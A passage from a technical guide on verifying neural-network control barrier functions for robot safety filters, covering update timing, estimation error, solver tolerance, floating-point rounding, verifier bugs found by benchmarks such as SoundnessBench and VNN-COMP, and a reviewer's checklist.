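The usual filter, with α = 1, would already be braking almost fully at that point, but it can fail when the cart is at rest against the wall. The control coefficient v/a is then zero, so the constraint puts no limit on u. If the planner commands full acceleration, the cart is 2.5 cm past the wall after one period and needs another 2.5 cm to stop. A continuous filter would correct this immediately.

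One possible remedy is to use region-by-region proofs. If one control satisfies the condition throughout a region, the controller can safely hold that control while the state stays there. If the state moves at a speed of at most V, the verifier can extend each region by VT on every side and prove the condition for the larger region. The controller must then apply the control the verifier chose.

Hu and colleagues simulated their training data in steps of 0.1 seconds. In one step, the point robot can move 0.1 m and change its speed by 0.1 m/s. On their default grid, that is half a cell in position and a whole cell in speed. With steps of this length, the border would be about as large as the boxes. At 100 updates per second, it would be a tenth of that size.

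Mulagaleti and Del Prete avoid the problem at the update times because their condition applies directly to the next state. Every moment between updates is within T/2 of an update, when φ ≤ 0, so φ can rise to at most L_φVT/2, where L_φ is the network's Lipschitz constant. With L_φ = 1.69, T = 0.1 and V = 1, that is about 0.085. Training the network to stay above this value at unsafe states would ensure that the system doesn't enter them between updates either.

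### State estimation error

The filter uses an estimate of the state. If entry i of the estimate is wrong by at most eᵢ, the true φ can exceed the estimated one by up to Σᵢ eᵢ|∂φ/∂xᵢ|, where each |∂φ/∂xᵢ| is the largest value near the estimate. For the cart at 10 m/s, errors of 0.2 m in distance and 0.1 m/s in speed can make the true φ exceed the estimated one by 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 m. The filter would then have to treat φ = −0.4 as the boundary, and the proof would have to hold there.

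The estimation error can also make the filter choose the wrong control. In the point-mass example, the two sides of the wedge need opposite controls. If the position is 0 and the true speed is 0.05 but the estimate is −0.05, the filter may choose u = 1, and φ rises at a rate of 1.07. Extending each region by the estimation error as well as VT guards against this. The proof then correctly fails wherever no single control works throughout the extended region.

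### Finding the control at run time

A proof that a suitable control exists does not guarantee that the filter will find it in time. An optimiser may reach its time limit, or stop once it satisfies the constraint to within a tolerance τ. This tolerance acts like a disturbance of size τ and can let φ reach τ/α.

When the allowed controls form a box, the filter can fall back on the corner determined by the signs of the control coefficients. Away from creases, this control satisfies the condition if any allowed control does. Finding it requires evaluating the gradient once, without an optimiser.

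### Rounding errors

Proofs usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that a verifier can certify false claims if it ignores rounding. They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims, and built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

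A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this does not cover the network that runs on the robot. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions and on the number format. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. They used such differences to build networks with a hidden switch that changes the output only on certain hardware or software, and every verifier they tested missed it.

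That attack needs a malicious designer. In an ordinary barrier network with moderate weights, rounding errors are usually far smaller than a margin of 0.01. They matter when the bound is barely below zero, or when the network comes from a source the reviewer has no reason to trust.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how the organisers of this annual contest tightened their rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof of a claim and another's counterexample to it could both count as correct. Inputs now have to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output meets the specification only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the result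 doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. A reviewer could treat barrier margins smaller than 10⁻⁴ as unsettled.

### Bugs in the verifier

Programming errors are a separate risk, and they are hard to notice. If one tool proves a difficult claim and no tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct or the tool may have a bug.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test for bugs in verification tools by planting counterexamples in 26 small classification networks. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 claims known to be false, so a tool that reports a proof of any of them has a bug.

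The established tools α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all did so. The first two failed on networks with average pooling because both used auto_LiRPA, a bounding library that wrongly assumed pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Two tools that share a library can therefore produce the same false result, and much of the code for verifying barrier functions also builds on CROWN.

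Marabou's false proofs included all ten claims for one tanh network. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver but did not find the cause. No tool produced a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks, which most resemble typical barrier networks. But SoundnessBench tests only bounds on the output, not the code that bounds the gradient and multiplies it by the dynamics, where several published formulas appear to be wrong.

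The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that every claim in the 2025 version was false. The 2026 version had 60 claims, some apparently true. Ladner and colleagues report one penalty for α,β-CROWN and eight for NeuralSAT. Across the main track, 8 of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result. Incorrect results include refutations without a valid counterexample, so not all of them were false proofs. PyRAT had no penalties, but it solved only 35% of the SoundnessBench claims, so it had fewer chances to be wrong.

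The results on safety certificates are more encouraging. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a neural certificate satisfies its safety constraints and forward invariance throughout a bounded state space, with the dynamics and a control policy built into the network. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. This supports using general-purpose verifiers when the controller is fixed, although two of the three were α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

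A reviewer can test a barrier verifier with functions known to be invalid. The diamond, the cart network with its crease at 5.8 m/s and the point-mass network all have failures that a reviewer can check by hand. A verifier that accepts any of them over a range that includes the failure is unsound. Planting a hidden violation in a larger network, as Zhou and colleagues did for classifiers, would be a harder test.

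Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. For a barrier function, a simple proof would list the final regions, with the control and the bounds for each. A small independent program could recompute the bounds without repeating the search and check that the regions cover the boundary.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. What did the program prove? Containment and the derivative condition, for every state in a stated range and with the real actuators' limits. If the proof fixes a controller, the machine uses that controller.
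2. How much of the boundary is unproved? None, or a short list of regions with a reason why the machine cannot reach each one.
3. Could the program have missed part of the boundary? No, because it discarded a region only when bounds on φ excluded zero. Checking the signs at the corners is not enough.
4. Can the state leave the modelled range while φ ≤ 0? No, because φ is positive on every face, or because the developer proved that a control keeps the state inside and the filter enforces it.
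5. How does the proof handle creases and zero gradients? The program treats every neuron that could be at zero as undecided, or uses an exact crease condition. It also rules out boundary states where a zero gradient would hide a failure.
6. What is the smallest margin? A number larger than the combined allowance for disturbances, model error and solver tolerance, with no part of it used twice.
7. Where do the limits on disturbances and sensor errors come from? Measurements and a physical argument for the worst case, including worn parts. An average error on test data is not enough.
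8. Does the control remain valid until the next update? Yes, because the proof covers regions extended by VT plus the estimation error, or applies to discrete time with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant and a limit on φ between updates.
9. Does the filter match the proof? It uses the same weights and input limits. If it applies the constraint throughout the set, so does the proof, with an α no larger than the filter's. It also has a tested fallback for when the optimiser fails.
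10. Has anyone tried to make the verifier fail? Yes. It rejected barrier functions with known violations, including violations at creases, and it accounts for rounding.
11. Can someone else check the result? Yes. The developer supplies the network, the model and the list of regions, and a program that does not share the verifier's bounding library has confirmed them.
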